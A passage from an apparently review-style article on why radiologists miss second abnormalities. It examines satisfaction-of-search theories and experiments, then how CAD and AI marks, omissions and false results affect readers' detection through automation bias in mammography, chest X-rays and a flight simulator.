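A more direct test, however, contradicted the simple version of resource depletion, in which people miss targets because their working memory is full. In *The Role of Working Memory in Dual-Target Visual Search*, Gorbunova, Kozlov and colleagues (2019) gave people something extra to remember while they searched. This should have increased misses, but in three experiments it did not. Instead, people did worse on the memory task when the display held two targets. They may have protected the search at the expense of the memory task, in which case the two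 tasks do compete.

Attention can also lapse briefly after a person finds something. When items appear one after another in the same place, people often miss a second target that follows the first by 200 to 500 milliseconds. Psychologists call this lapse the attentional blink. *Self-Induced Attentional Blink* reports a similar lapse in ordinary search, when people looked at a second target shortly after looking at the first. This can explain only some of the misses on X-rays. In the 1991 chest experiment, radiologists found nodules and native abnormalities about seven seconds apart on average, and in the 1998 experiment they looked at missed abnormalities for far longer than an attentional blink lasts.

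The attentional template theory has the same timing problem. Adamo and Schmidt (2024), in *The Attentional Template Theory of Multiple-target Search Errors*, tested it in three behavioural experiments and one that recorded brain activity. People searched for up to two letters, which could differ in shape and rotation. As the theory predicts, they missed the second target more often when it differed from the first, and a brain response associated with recognising targets was smaller in those cases. But the effect of similarity appeared at search durations of a second or less. A template that lasts about a second could affect little of a 46-second reading unless something keeps renewing it.

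### Expecting another target

People seldom stop searching as soon as they find something. Adamo and colleagues cite eye-tracking work by Cain and others in which observers usually went on to look at more items. In a later experiment, however, people who searched for less time after finding the first target missed more second targets, even after the researchers accounted for how well each person sustained attention in a separate task.

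Stothart and Brockmole examined whether people's expectations help explain why they miss second targets. After participants found the first target, they were sometimes asked whether they expected another. Those who tended to expect one searched longer and missed fewer second targets. Brunyé and colleagues similarly describe stopping as a judgement about whether another find is likely and valuable enough to justify the time. They cite an experiment in which detection fell from about 93% to 70% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

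A reader may therefore stop searching early without feeling satisfied. They may stop because continuing no longer seems worthwhile, and the first finding can affect that judgment.

### Faces hidden in forests

Hollingworth and colleagues designed their 2026 experiments to measure search time without including the time people spend reporting what they find. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles and asked people to find the "ghosts". They used a similarity algorithm to help place one face where it stood out from the background (the easy face) and another where it blended in (the hard face). They made three versions of each of 36 scenes, one with both faces, one with only the easy face and one with only the hard face. Each participant saw one version of each scene.

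Sixty people aged 18 to 30, with no training in radiology, searched these scenes and 24 others that contained either one easy face or none. They clicked on each face they found, rated their confidence, said whether it looked happy or angry, and then kept searching until they chose to stop. They had 30 minutes for all 60 scenes, an average of 30 seconds each. Eighteen radiologists at the 2023 European Congress of Radiology did a version with 30 scenes.

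| Result | Lay participants | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Easy face found when alone | 95.0% | 96.3% |
| Easy face found when the hard face was also there | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| Hard face found when alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Hard face found when the easy face was also there | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Time before giving up on a hard face that was alone | 16.5 s | 31.9 s |
| Time before ending the search after finding only the easy face | 12.8 s | 21.2 s |

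The easy face lowered detection of the hard one by about 10 percentage points among lay participants and 18.5 points among radiologists. These figures count every scene, so they avoid the selection bias that Becker and colleagues identified. Hollingworth and colleagues also applied Becker's correction to the scenes in which people found the easy face first or found only that face. Lay participants found 46.2% of the hard faces in those scenes, compared with the 55.4% expected if the easy face had no influence. Radiologists found 47.4%, compared with an expected 66.3%.

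Not counting the time they spent reporting, lay participants searched for 3.7 seconds less when they had found the easy face than when they had found nothing. A programming error prevented the team from subtracting radiologists' reporting time. The true difference for radiologists was probably larger than the table suggests, because reporting an easy face took lay participants 3.8 seconds.

To see whether stopping early was connected with missing faces, the team measured how long each lay participant kept searching after finding an easy face that was alone in its scene. Participants' averages ranged from 2.4 to 21.2 seconds. People who searched for longer found more of the hard faces in scenes with two faces (r = 0.54), but this might show only that persistent people find more faces of every kind. Their detection of hard faces also dropped less when an easy face was present (r = −0.32, p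 = 0.014), which is better evidence of a connection. This correlation accounts for about a tenth of the variation between people in that drop. The true relationship could be stronger, because each person's score was based on 12 scenes of each kind and was therefore noisy. Because the team did not assign search times, the correlation cannot prove that stopping caused the misses.

When lay participants did find the hard face, they took about as long with the easy face present (7.1 seconds of search) as without it (7.7 seconds). If the first find had left them with less attention, one might expect the second to take longer, so this result also fits early termination better than resource depletion. The comparison is not decisive, because people who stop early never make the slowest finds. Hollingworth and colleagues do not rule out perceptual set or resource depletion, and they did not track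 eye movements, so nobody knows how many of the missed faces people had looked at.

### How well do forests stand in for X-rays?

Forest scenes resemble medical images in ways that rows of letters do not. Both lack separate items to check off, their targets blend into a dense background, and a searcher can never be sure of having finished. Earlier experiments with letters may have made stopping early less tempting because people could see what they had left to search.

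However, stopping sooner after a find was partly a sensible response to the experiment's unusual odds. Of the 60 scenes each lay participant saw, 48 contained at least one face, so someone who had found nothing had good reason to keep looking. Only 12 of the 36 scenes with an easy face also contained a hard one, so someone who had found the easy face had less reason to continue. In a clinic where most X-rays are normal, a radiologist who has found nothing has much less reason to keep looking, and the gap in search time might shrink. A patient with one injury may well have others, which is a reason to search longer after the first find.

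Time pressure may also have contributed to the radiologists' result, since they used an average of 26.9 of their 30 seconds per scene. Lay participants averaged only 18.6 seconds and still showed the effect, so the deadline cannot be the whole cause. The larger drop among radiologists may be chance, because each radiologist saw only six scenes of each type and their 18.5-point drop amounts to 20 faces across the whole group.

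Radiologists also couldn't use their knowledge of where disease tends to appear and which abnormalities occur together, since it doesn't help them find a face among trees. The experiment is good evidence that people, including radiologists, can stop searching sooner after finding one camouflaged target. It cannot establish how often this happens with X-rays, where the 1998 gaze data point to failures of recognition.

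### When the first finding is already in writing

A pre-filled report states the first finding before the search begins, and the text stays on the screen. The expected effect on the rest of the search depends on whether readers stop looking after the first finding or keep looking and fail to see others.

If readers stop once they know that an image is abnormal, a draft that lists an effusion could shorten the search from the start. The radiologist would confirm the effusion, look around briefly and sign. Eye tracking should then show less gaze on regions the draft does not mention, and many of the missed findings should be ones the radiologist never fixated. The draft should cause more misses on CT than on a single X-ray. Radiologists should also add fewer false findings, since they would inspect less of the image. In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*,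 Berbaum and Caldwell found somewhat stricter reporting with simulated CAD prompts than in earlier experiments without them (p = 0.052), and suggested that readers may have searched less.

A radiologist who believes that the software lists everything it can detect will expect little beyond the effusion, and so will stop searching sooner. This complicates the prediction, because search times would not distinguish the effect of that expectation from that of the listed effusion itself.

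Perceptual set predicts that after reading "small left pleural effusion", a radiologist will be quick to notice an effusion on the right and slow to notice a different kind of finding, such as a pneumothorax or a broken rib. This could happen without any change in total reading time. If the virtual mammogram results carry over, trainees should show this pattern more than experienced radiologists. Words may prime a reader less than the sight of an abnormality does, but the radiologist will usually look at the effusion to check it, and so will soon see an example.

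If the resource-depletion account is right, a draft could help, because the radiologist need not remember an effusion that is already written down. Similarly, Cain and Mitroff's participants no longer had to keep track of a target once it had changed colour. A listed finding should then cause fewer misses than one the radiologist finds unaided. The benefit might be smaller for text than for a mark on the image, since the radiologist has to remember the words while working out which shadow on the X-ray they describe. A long list could cancel the benefit. With nearly five findings per X-ray, as in the Mainz test, misses should increase with the number of listed findings the radiologist still has to check.

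According to the attentional template theory, a listed effusion should do little harm if the radiologist relies on the draft to record the effusion, because no template then occupies working memory. But if every glance at the draft brings the effusion back to mind, the template is renewed before it fades, and a bias that lasts about a second in letter searches could persist through the whole reading. Radiologists should then miss more findings that differ from the listed one while the text is visible, and covering the text after they have read it should reduce those misses.

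## Does a finding supplied by software or an earlier report reduce search for others?

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software for lung nodules lets researchers isolate the effect of a supplied finding on a radiologist's search. The software marks only suspected nodules on a chest image, so the lack of other marks should not reassure a radiologist about a pneumothorax or a broken rib.

### Software that looks only for nodules

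Berbaum and Caldwell tested whether a perfect CAD system would reduce satisfaction of search. Sixteen observers read 57 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule, and half of the X-rays also showed native abnormalities. A white dot on a small printed copy of the X-ray marked every added nodule, and the marks were never wrong. The observers checked the marked spot on the film, ticked a box to accept or reject the mark, and then described anything else they saw. Radiologists work through a pre-filled form in much the same way.

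The nodules still made readers less accurate on the native abnormalities, reducing the area under the ROC curve from 0.68 to 0.65 (one-tailed p < 0.05). This drop did not differ significantly from the one the team had found in an earlier experiment without marks (p = 0.52). The marks therefore did not remove satisfaction of search, and there is no sign that they made it worse.

This is weak evidence that the marks had no effect. The comparison is between two separate experiments, and the drop was only 0.03 to begin with, so a modest change in either direction would be hard to detect. The marks also did not greatly change the number of nodules readers reported, which was 49 with marks and 43 without (apparently averages out of 57). Readers would have found most of the nodules anyway, so the marks mainly made finding them quicker or easier.

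In their 2021 review, Adamo and colleagues contrast this result with a later CT study, *Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest* (Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues, 2013). In that study, 15 residents and fellows read 51 chest CTs, 24 of which showed subtle nodules. The nodules were the test abnormalities, and the team added various other abnormalities as distractions. Readers first saw scans with and without the added abnormalities in mixed order. In a later session, simulated CAD marked the nodules on the scans with added abnormalities.

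The added abnormalities did not reduce detection of the nodules. Schartz and colleagues suggest that readers found so few nodules, even on the simpler scans, that a drop would not have shown. The CAD marks greatly improved nodule detection without reducing detection of the other abnormalities.

That second result bears more directly on drafts. The nodules and the other abnormalities were there whether or not the software marked anything, so the comparison separates the effect of supplying a finding from the effect of its presence. Berbaum and Caldwell could not separate the two, because only the X-rays with added nodules had marks. In the CT comparison, however, readers had already seen the scans before the marked session, and this familiarity could have hidden a small increase in missed abnormalities. If the added abnormalities were easy to see, a marked nodule was also unlikely to make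 readers miss them.

The two studies disagree less than the review implies. One found that satisfaction of search persisted despite the marks, and the other found none even without them. In both studies, marking a nodule did not make readers miss more than the nodule's presence alone would have.

Schartz and colleagues also held a session without marks in which none of the scans had added abnormalities. Readers detected substantially more nodules than when they had read such scans mixed with ones that did have added abnormalities. What readers expect to find can therefore strongly affect what they detect. If the list in a draft narrows what a radiologist looks for, the radiologist might detect more findings of the listed kinds but miss more of the others.

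### Marks on some targets but not others

Mammography software looks for masses and clusters of calcifications. Its marks can distract a radiologist, who may also take the absence of marks in part of the breast as reassurance that the area contains neither.

In *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms*, Poller, Zheng and colleagues (2002) had one reader search 120 mammograms that showed 57 masses and 38 calcification clusters. One condition had no marks. In the other four, marks covered 90% or 50% of the abnormalities, with an average of 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. The reader ignored every marked spot and reported only unmarked suspicious areas.

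The reader found 76% of the abnormalities when there were no marks, but only 43% to 60% of the unmarked ones when there were marks elsewhere. Detection was lower with two false marks per image than with 0.5. Extra false marks do not change how many real abnormalities remain unmarked, so this further drop looks more like a result of distraction than of reassurance.

The detection rate for unmarked abnormalities is imprecise, though, because marking 90% of 95 abnormalities leaves only about ten unmarked, and one extra miss would lower the rate by about ten percentage points. Comparing it with 76% is fair only if the unmarked abnormalities were as easy to see as the others. Results from one reader also cannot show how radiologists in general respond.

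Psychologists have since tested larger groups on artificial displays. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe used red circles to imitate CAD marks. People looked at less of the display when circles were present, and they were more likely to miss a target if a circle surrounded a non-target elsewhere. But they did not answer any sooner.

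Moher and colleagues asked 163 people to look for a T among L shapes behind visual noise that resembled breast tissue. One-third of the displays contained a T. One group saw no circles. The other two groups saw a circle on every display with a T and on half of the displays without a T. When there was a T, the circle surrounded it 75% of the time for one group and 25% for the other.

| Result | No circles | 75% group | 25% group |
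|---|---|---|---|
| T found when the circle was on it | 63% (no circle) | 89% | 84% |
| T found when the circle was elsewhere | 63% (no circle) | 42% | 62% |
| Time taken to answer correctly that there was no T, with a circle present | 4.4 s (no circle) | 3.3 s | 4.5 s |

The circles were equally conspicuous in both groups, so conspicuousness alone cannot explain the extra misses. People cut their search short only when the circles were usually right. This was sensible to some extent, because when a circle surrounded an L, there was a T elsewhere in 20% of trials in the 75% group and 43% in the 25% group, based on the trial counts. (Moher and colleagues give 12.5% and 37.5%, which are shares of all trials with a circle.) Participants noticed the difference, estimating 23% and 37% on average.

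These displays never contained more than one T, so a circle in the wrong place was a false mark, not a correct first finding. Someone who rejects a false circle has seen the software fail, whereas a radiologist who confirms an effusion listed in a draft has seen it get something right, which might increase their trust in the rest of the draft. Marks may also affect judgment after the search. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when the mark was in the wrong place.

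The experiments suggest that marks do more harm when readers can infer something from the absence of a mark. In the nodule studies, readers could not do this, and the marks did not measurably reduce detection of other abnormalities. In the mammogram and letter studies, the marked and unmarked targets were of the same kind, and people missed more of the unmarked ones. But the studies also differ in their readers, their images and how often the marks were wrong.

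### Contrast material as a kind of marking

Contrast material also highlights part of an image, and readers of contrast examinations miss more abnormalities in the regions without contrast, even though nobody would take those regions to be free of disease. According to Adamo and colleagues, Franken's team speculated that the bright areas drew readers' attention, so readers did not explore abnormalities in the duller areas. Berbaum's group recorded readers' gaze on abdominal examinations, and the recordings support this explanation.

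Harm can therefore occur without reassurance. It is less clear how far this applies to draft reports. Contrast material changes the brightness of a whole structure, a CAD mark adds a small symbol, and a written finding leaves the image unchanged. If harm depends on how strongly part of the image attracts the eye, a sentence about an effusion should do less harm than contrast material.

### Does gaze leave the unmarked regions?

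Eye tracking suggests that radiologists reading mammograms neglect the rest of the image to some extent when AI marks part of it. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues compared screening mammograms read with and without an AI system that marks suspicious regions and scores them, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. According to the Radiological Society of North America's news report *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, 12 radiologists read examinations from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI, the radiologists were more accurate overall and looked longer at the regions that contained lesions. There was no evidence that total reading time changed, but their gaze covered less of the breast.

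It is unclear whether the marked lesions drew the radiologists' gaze away from the rest of the image. Gommers told RSNA that low AI scores probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. Much of the drop in coverage might therefore come from examinations on which the AI had found little or nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a pilot study in which fixation rates fell when the AI wrongly gave a negative result, which also suggests that the AI reassured readers. To measure how much a marked lesion draws gaze away from other areas, researchers would have to compare coverage with and without AI only in women with a marked lesion.

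Searching less of an image is not always harmful, since experts ordinarily search less than novices do. Gommers and colleagues found no evidence that sensitivity changed. But if a reading counts as correct whenever the radiologist recalls a woman who has cancer, a radiologist who confirms the marked lesion but overlooks a second one is still scored as correct.

On chest X-rays, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found the opposite change in coverage, with radiologists' gaze covering about 10 percentage points more of the lungs when software boxes marked suspected nodules or masses. Three radiologists read 180 X-rays with the boxes, then read them again without boxes at least two weeks later. The gaze analysis was limited to X-rays on which a box correctly marked a single lesion, of which there were 96 before exclusions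 for poor tracking. With boxes, the radiologists first looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and spent 1.3 seconds longer on it. They spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole X-ray, so about 3.6 of the extra seconds went to areas outside the lesion.

Matsumoto and colleagues describe this as finding the lesion fast and then verifying it thoroughly. But everyone read with boxes first, so the later readings without boxes may have been quicker and narrower because the radiologists had practised the task. The radiologists also knew that the boxes had a stated sensitivity of 80%, which gave them a reason to keep looking. The study could not show whether broader coverage helps anyone find a second abnormality, because each of these X-rays had only one nodule or mass and the radiologists assessed only the lungs.

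In *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Belde, Kapaj and colleagues had six residents and six expert chest radiologists read 50 X-rays before, with and after AI assistance. They laid a 7 × 7 grid over each image and recorded the sequence of squares where each reader's gaze paused. They compared sequences by normalised Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another and adjusts for length. The residents' sequences became much less alike when they used AI and stayed less alike afterwards. The similarity of the experts' sequences did not change significantly.

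The residents may have changed the order in which they looked at regions without neglecting the unmarked ones. Suppose a reader visits squares A, B, C and D in that order on one X-ray and A, C, B and D on the next. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions out of four squares, so the distance is 0.5 even though the reader looked at the same places. Residents might go to a mark first and then search everything else. The lasting change is also hard to attribute to AI without a group that read the X-rays three times unaided, because residents may scan differently once they know the task. With only six experts, Belde and colleagues could easily have missed a small change in the experts' scanning.

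### Repeating an earlier report's omission

Radiologists were repeating omissions from earlier reports long before AI wrote drafts, an error they call "satisfaction of report". When a patient returns for another X-ray, the radiologist can usually read the previous report. Suppose it mentions a left pleural effusion but omits a small pneumothorax on the right. The next radiologist checks whether the effusion has grown and, seeing no mention of a pneumothorax, misses it too.

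In *Fool me twice*, Kim and Mansfield (2014) reviewed patients' records and found that delayed diagnoses caused by reading errors often persisted across several examinations. According to Medality's recorded lecture *Research and Classification of Errors*, the title refers to patients who came back with a finding that a radiologist had missed the first time and that was missed again at the next reading.

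A radiologist can also repeat an earlier report's wrong explanation of an abnormality that both radiologists saw. AuntMinnieEurope's *Why errors in radiology are no easy matter* lists repeating a colleague's error as a cause of interpretive mistakes, in which a radiologist notices an abnormality but misjudges its importance. If the first report calls a tumour a scar, the second radiologist may see the tumour and agree that it is a scar. This is closer to accepting an incorrect statement in a draft than to overlooking a finding that the draft omits.

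A review of past cases can show that errors persist in practice, sometimes through several examinations, and which abnormalities and delays are involved. But it cannot easily show that the earlier report caused the later miss, because a missed abnormality is often one that any radiologist might miss.

Suppose that 100 patients each have an abnormality on two successive X-rays. In 80 patients it is obvious and nobody misses it. In the other 20 it is faint, and radiologists miss it half the time. The first radiologist therefore misses 10 of the 100 abnormalities. If a second radiologist reads the next X-rays without seeing any reports, they will miss about 5 of those 10. Their miss rate is 50% for abnormalities the first radiologist missed and 10% overall, even though no report influenced them.

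Records of delayed diagnoses also leave out patients whose next radiologist noticed the omission in time, so nobody can use these records to calculate how often an error in one report carries over into the next.

Hindsight also makes it harder to judge whether a reading was an error. Brady points out that this judgment often depends on expert opinion, and that some abnormalities are visible only in retrospect. A reviewer who knows that a patient turned out to have cancer also knows where to look for it.

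Assigning causes is harder still. Kim and Mansfield revised a classification that Renfrew and others proposed in 1992. Radiopaedia's *Errors in diagnostic radiology* lists three of the original categories, complacency, faulty reasoning and lack of knowledge, and defines each as noticing a finding but attributing it to the wrong cause. They differ mainly in what the radiologist knew or was thinking, which a patient's record seldom shows. Satisfaction of report is hard to identify for the same reason, since a record may show that an earlier report was available, but not whether the radiologist read it before looking at the image or ever looked at the abnormality.

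An experiment could answer this question by giving radiologists the same images and randomly assigning them to receive either the earlier report or no report. The result would still not apply directly to drafts. An earlier report gives the radiologist a reason to look again because it describes an older image and a pneumothorax may have developed since, whereas a draft describes the current image. On the other hand, a radiologist may trust a colleague's signed report more than text from software.

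### How a supplied finding differs from one the reader found

A supplied finding spares the reader the effort of detecting it. If that effort caused satisfaction of search, Berbaum and Caldwell's marks should have reduced the effect, but there is no good evidence that they did. However, readers still had to examine and judge each marked spot.

The supplied finding also stays in view. Removing found targets reduced misses in letter searches, and Adamo and colleagues suggest testing whether hiding abnormalities after a reader has marked them does the same. Neither nodule study varied how long the marks stayed visible, so they can't show whether a permanent list does more harm than a brief prompt.

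The biggest difference may be that a list of findings seems complete. A radiologist who finds an effusion unaided has no assurance that anyone has checked for a pneumothorax. A draft that lists the effusion looks like the result of a full reading, even if the software cannot detect a pneumothorax. Readers in the nodule experiments had no reason to think that a mark on a nodule meant the rest of the chest was clear, so the lack of added harm in those experiments may not hold for a draft that appears to cover the whole image.

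## Do readers miss what software missed more often than they accept what it wrongly marked?

Researchers can measure how much the lack of a mark reassures readers by comparing how often readers miss the same abnormality when they work unaided and when they use software that failed to mark it. A similar comparison for false marks shows whether readers reject those marks more reliably than they find abnormalities the software missed.

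### Omissions and false recommendations in a flight simulator

In a classic flight-simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without one missed 3% of the same events, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). Students with the aid also followed 65% of its false recommendations.

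The aid's false recommendations therefore led to more errors than its omissions did. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because students without an aid had no recommendations to follow, so only the omission rate has a baseline. But those students had little reason to press a reset button while the gauges were normal, so the aid probably caused most of the 65%.

Students could check a recommendation just by glancing at a gauge or map, but they also had to track a moving target with a joystick the whole time, and the aid gave correct directions on 88 of the 100 events. Relying on it helped overall. Skitka reports that students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 events on average, compared with 83.7 for students without it. Students who thought more of the recommendations were wrong made fewer errors of both kinds.

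In a second experiment, with 144 students, training that explained both kinds of error reduced the average number of false recommendations students followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six. It did not reduce omission errors, and working in pairs reduced neither kind. A trained student can check each recommendation as it appears, but nothing signals an omission, so guarding against one means watching every gauge all the time.

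Professional training did not prevent commission errors either. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The same pilots later wrote in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### Cancers that CAD left unmarked

In mammography, the result was the opposite. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 British screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms, half of them with cancer. They were told to look at the films before checking a printout of the CAD system's marks. Of the 30 cancer cases, the software had marked the cancer in 10, only the wrong places in 11 and nothing in 9.

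The readers missed so many cancers that the team recruited 19 other readers to examine the same films without CAD. The table shows how often each group correctly decided whether to recall a woman for more tests.

| Type of case | Correct without CAD | Correct with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong places | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, no marks | 46% | 21% |
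| Normal, false marks | 87% | 92% |
| Normal, no marks | 88% | 94% |

With CAD, readers detected fewer than half as many of the cancers it left unmarked as they did without it, but false marks did not lead them to recall more healthy women. The drop in detection was larger in cases with no marks at all than in cases with marks elsewhere. If distraction were the main problem, the drop should have been larger in the cases with marks elsewhere, although the unmarked cancers were also harder to see.

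Some of the loss may have come from a general reluctance to recall patients rather than from missing marks. The CAD group recalled fewer cases of every type, including the correctly marked cancers, which the marks should have helped them find. The team did not assign readers to the two groups at random, so the CAD group may have been more reluctant to begin with. The nine-point loss on correctly marked cancers was not statistically significant. If reluctance explains that loss and lowered recall of unmarked cancers by the same amount, about 16 of the 25 points lost on unmarked cancers remain unexplained.

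Alberdi and colleagues also checked whether some of the cancers were invisible by showing six experienced readers where each one was. From the readers' comments, they judged that six cancers were probably undetectable on the films. With those cancers excluded, readers detected 54% of unmarked cancers unaided and 33% with CAD, so a gap of 21 percentage points remained.

The readers' past experience with the software was misleading. All 20 had used it in an earlier trial, in which each set of 60 cases included only one or two cancers without any marks. The new set had nine, and nobody warned them. Only ten readers returned the questionnaire afterwards, but five of those thought the marks had been more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

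Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed cancers. Readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks, or they may have noticed something ambiguous and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. The earlier trial offers some support for the second explanation. When readers were unsure about a normal case without CAD, seeing its output tended to move them towards the correct decision not to recall.

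### The same readers with and without AI

A group at the University of Nottingham led by Yan Chen avoided comparing different readers by testing the same readers twice. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which *Radiology* published in full in July. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read them again with commercial AI software that outlined every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100.

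Forty of the women had cancer. The AI had marked 26 of the cancers and missed 14. It had also put false marks on 14 of the 20 normal mammograms.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI (p = 0.002), so a typical reader detected ten of these cancers unaided but only five or six with AI. On the 14 normal cases that the AI wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39% (p = 0.004). A typical reader wrongly recalled 11 of these women unaided and eight or nine with AI.

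With AI, the typical reader was wrong on 61% of the cancers it missed and 61% of the cases it falsely marked. Compared with unaided reading, however, errors rose by 32 percentage points on the missed cancers and fell by 18 points on the falsely marked cases.

False marks added no errors overall, partly because these mammograms already looked suspicious. The readers wrongly recalled most of these women before seeing any marks, probably because some of the shadows that the software wrongly marked also misled the readers. A typical reader had judged only three of the 14 cases correctly, so there were few correct decisions for false marks to change.

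A mark with a low score may also reassure a reader. AuntMinnie shows one normal mammogram on which the software placed three marks, two scored 35 out of 100 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read it unaided, but only two did with AI. The study counts these marks as false positives, but a reader who was already worried could take a score of 35 as advice not to recall. Readers may also have dropped suspicions about places the software left unmarked.

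### Fixed order and too many cancers

All ten readers worked unaided first, so any other change between the two sessions could look like an effect of the AI. The six-week gap should have weakened their memory of individual cases. But if the readers had become more reluctant to recall women in the second session, they would have missed more cancers and made fewer false recalls, which is the pattern the study found. General reluctance should also reduce recalls for the 26 correctly marked cancers, whereas trust in the software should not. Giving half the readers the AI first would have guarded against this problem better.

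The high share of cancers creates a related problem, and *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* shows that it can strongly affect readers. In that study, radiologists reread 758 screening examinations, half from women with cancer, both with and without AI. The team had calibrated the AI to perform like radiologists in ordinary screening.

| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
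|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Reader study without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Reader study with AI | 75% | 86% |

With so many cancers among the cases, the radiologists recalled far more women than in ordinary screening. They recalled fewer with AI, though still more than in ordinary screening. With AI they missed 39 cancers that they had detected without it, and detected 16 that they had missed without it. In the Nottingham experiment, too, the readers may have been unusually suspicious when they worked unaided. If so, both their unaided sensitivity of 71% and the loss of sensitivity with AI were greater than they would be in a clinic.

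The Nottingham cases also included an unusually large number of software errors. The AI's result was negative for 20 women, and 14 of them had cancer. A reader who noticed this would have stopped trusting negative results. In a clinic, negative results are nearly always right, so readers may trust them more than they did in the experiment. Because of these opposing biases, the 32-point drop is a poor estimate of what happens in practice and could be too high or too low.

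Readers can detect more cancers overall with software even if they miss many more of the cancers it fails to mark. Suppose software misses 100 of 1,000 cancers, and readers detect 71 of those 100 unaided but only 39 with the software. They miss 32 more cancers in that group, but they still detect more overall if the software's marks help them find at least 33 more of the other 900. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes two radiologists on a real-world programme in which AI raised generalists' screening performance to the level of specialists.

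### Did the readers look less carefully?

The changes in gaze were small. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers paused their gaze 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it (p = 0.03), a difference of less than one pause over a 25-second reading. On the falsely marked normal cases, the pauses were shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. AuntMinnie reports the shorter pauses for the missed cancers, but Taib and colleagues' abstract reports them for the falsely marked cases.

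*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib and colleagues, who conclude that readers searched less and therefore failed to detect lesions. That may be true, but the number of pauses per second does not show whether the reader's gaze reached the cancer.

A larger change in gaze does not necessarily reduce detection. Gommers and colleagues found no clear change in sensitivity with AI, although gaze coverage fell by about 14%, from 11.1% to 9.5% of the breast area, according to HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography*. In the Nottingham study, detection of the cancers that the software missed fell by almost half, although gaze hardly changed. This suggests that readers saw at least some of these cancers and dismissed them, as Alberdi and colleagues proposed.

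### Second readers after an AI or a colleague

Many screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared how second readers performed when the first reader was an AI system or a radiologist. The AI and the radiologists had almost the same sensitivity when they read first, so the comparison shows how many cancers the second reader added.

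| First reader | Sensitivity after first reading | Sensitivity after second reading | Specificity after first reading | Specificity after second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| AI | 83.6% | 85.2% | 71.5% | 79.5% |

When the first reader was an AI, second readers raised specificity by eight percentage points but sensitivity by only 1.6, compared with a 6.4-point rise in sensitivity when the first reader was a radiologist. They therefore corrected many of the AI's false recalls but few of its misses. They still left some of its excess false recalls uncorrected, since the final specificity was lower than after a radiologist. The study's confidence interval for the AI's sensitivity was wide (76% to 91%), so the differences in sensitivity may come from only a few cancers.

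### Chest X-rays with false results

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) found that false positives misled readers. Five radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They read the X-rays first without AI, then three more times with results that they believed came from different AI programs but that one of the researchers had chosen. Each X-ray had the label "Normal" or "Abnormal" in the corner, and the experimenter also read the result aloud.

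The labels were wrong on 12 X-rays. Four patients with cancer had the label "Normal", and radiologists missed these cancers 2.7% of the time without AI but 21% to 33% of the time with it. Eight people without cancer had the label "Abnormal". Radiologists recommended an unnecessary CT for them 51% of the time without AI and 80% to 86% of the time with it.

False positives therefore did at least as much harm as false negatives. The estimates are rough because five radiologists judging four cancers made only 20 decisions per session, and the session without AI always came first.

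The following table compares error rates in the four experiments. The two middle columns give the rates of missed events or cancers, and the last two give those of false responses or recalls.

| Experiment | Software missed it: unaided | Software missed it: aided | False mark or advice: unaided | False mark or advice: aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator | 3% | 41% | No baseline | 65% |
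| Mammograms with CAD (no marks on the cancer cases) | 54% | 79% | 13% | 8% |
| Mammograms with AI | 29% | 61% | 79% | 61% |
| Chest X-rays with invented AI results | 3% | 21–33% | 51% | 80–86% |

In every experiment, people missed more findings when the software had missed them too. The effect of false marks varied. In the Nottingham study, readers were already wrong about most of the falsely marked cases, so the marks could add few errors. That cannot explain the CAD result, because unaided readers recalled only 13% of those normal cases. False marks could have caused many more recalls there, but apparently caused none.

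### Wrong categories and persuasive explanations

Wrong advice strongly influences radiologists when they have to choose a category. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast findings. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

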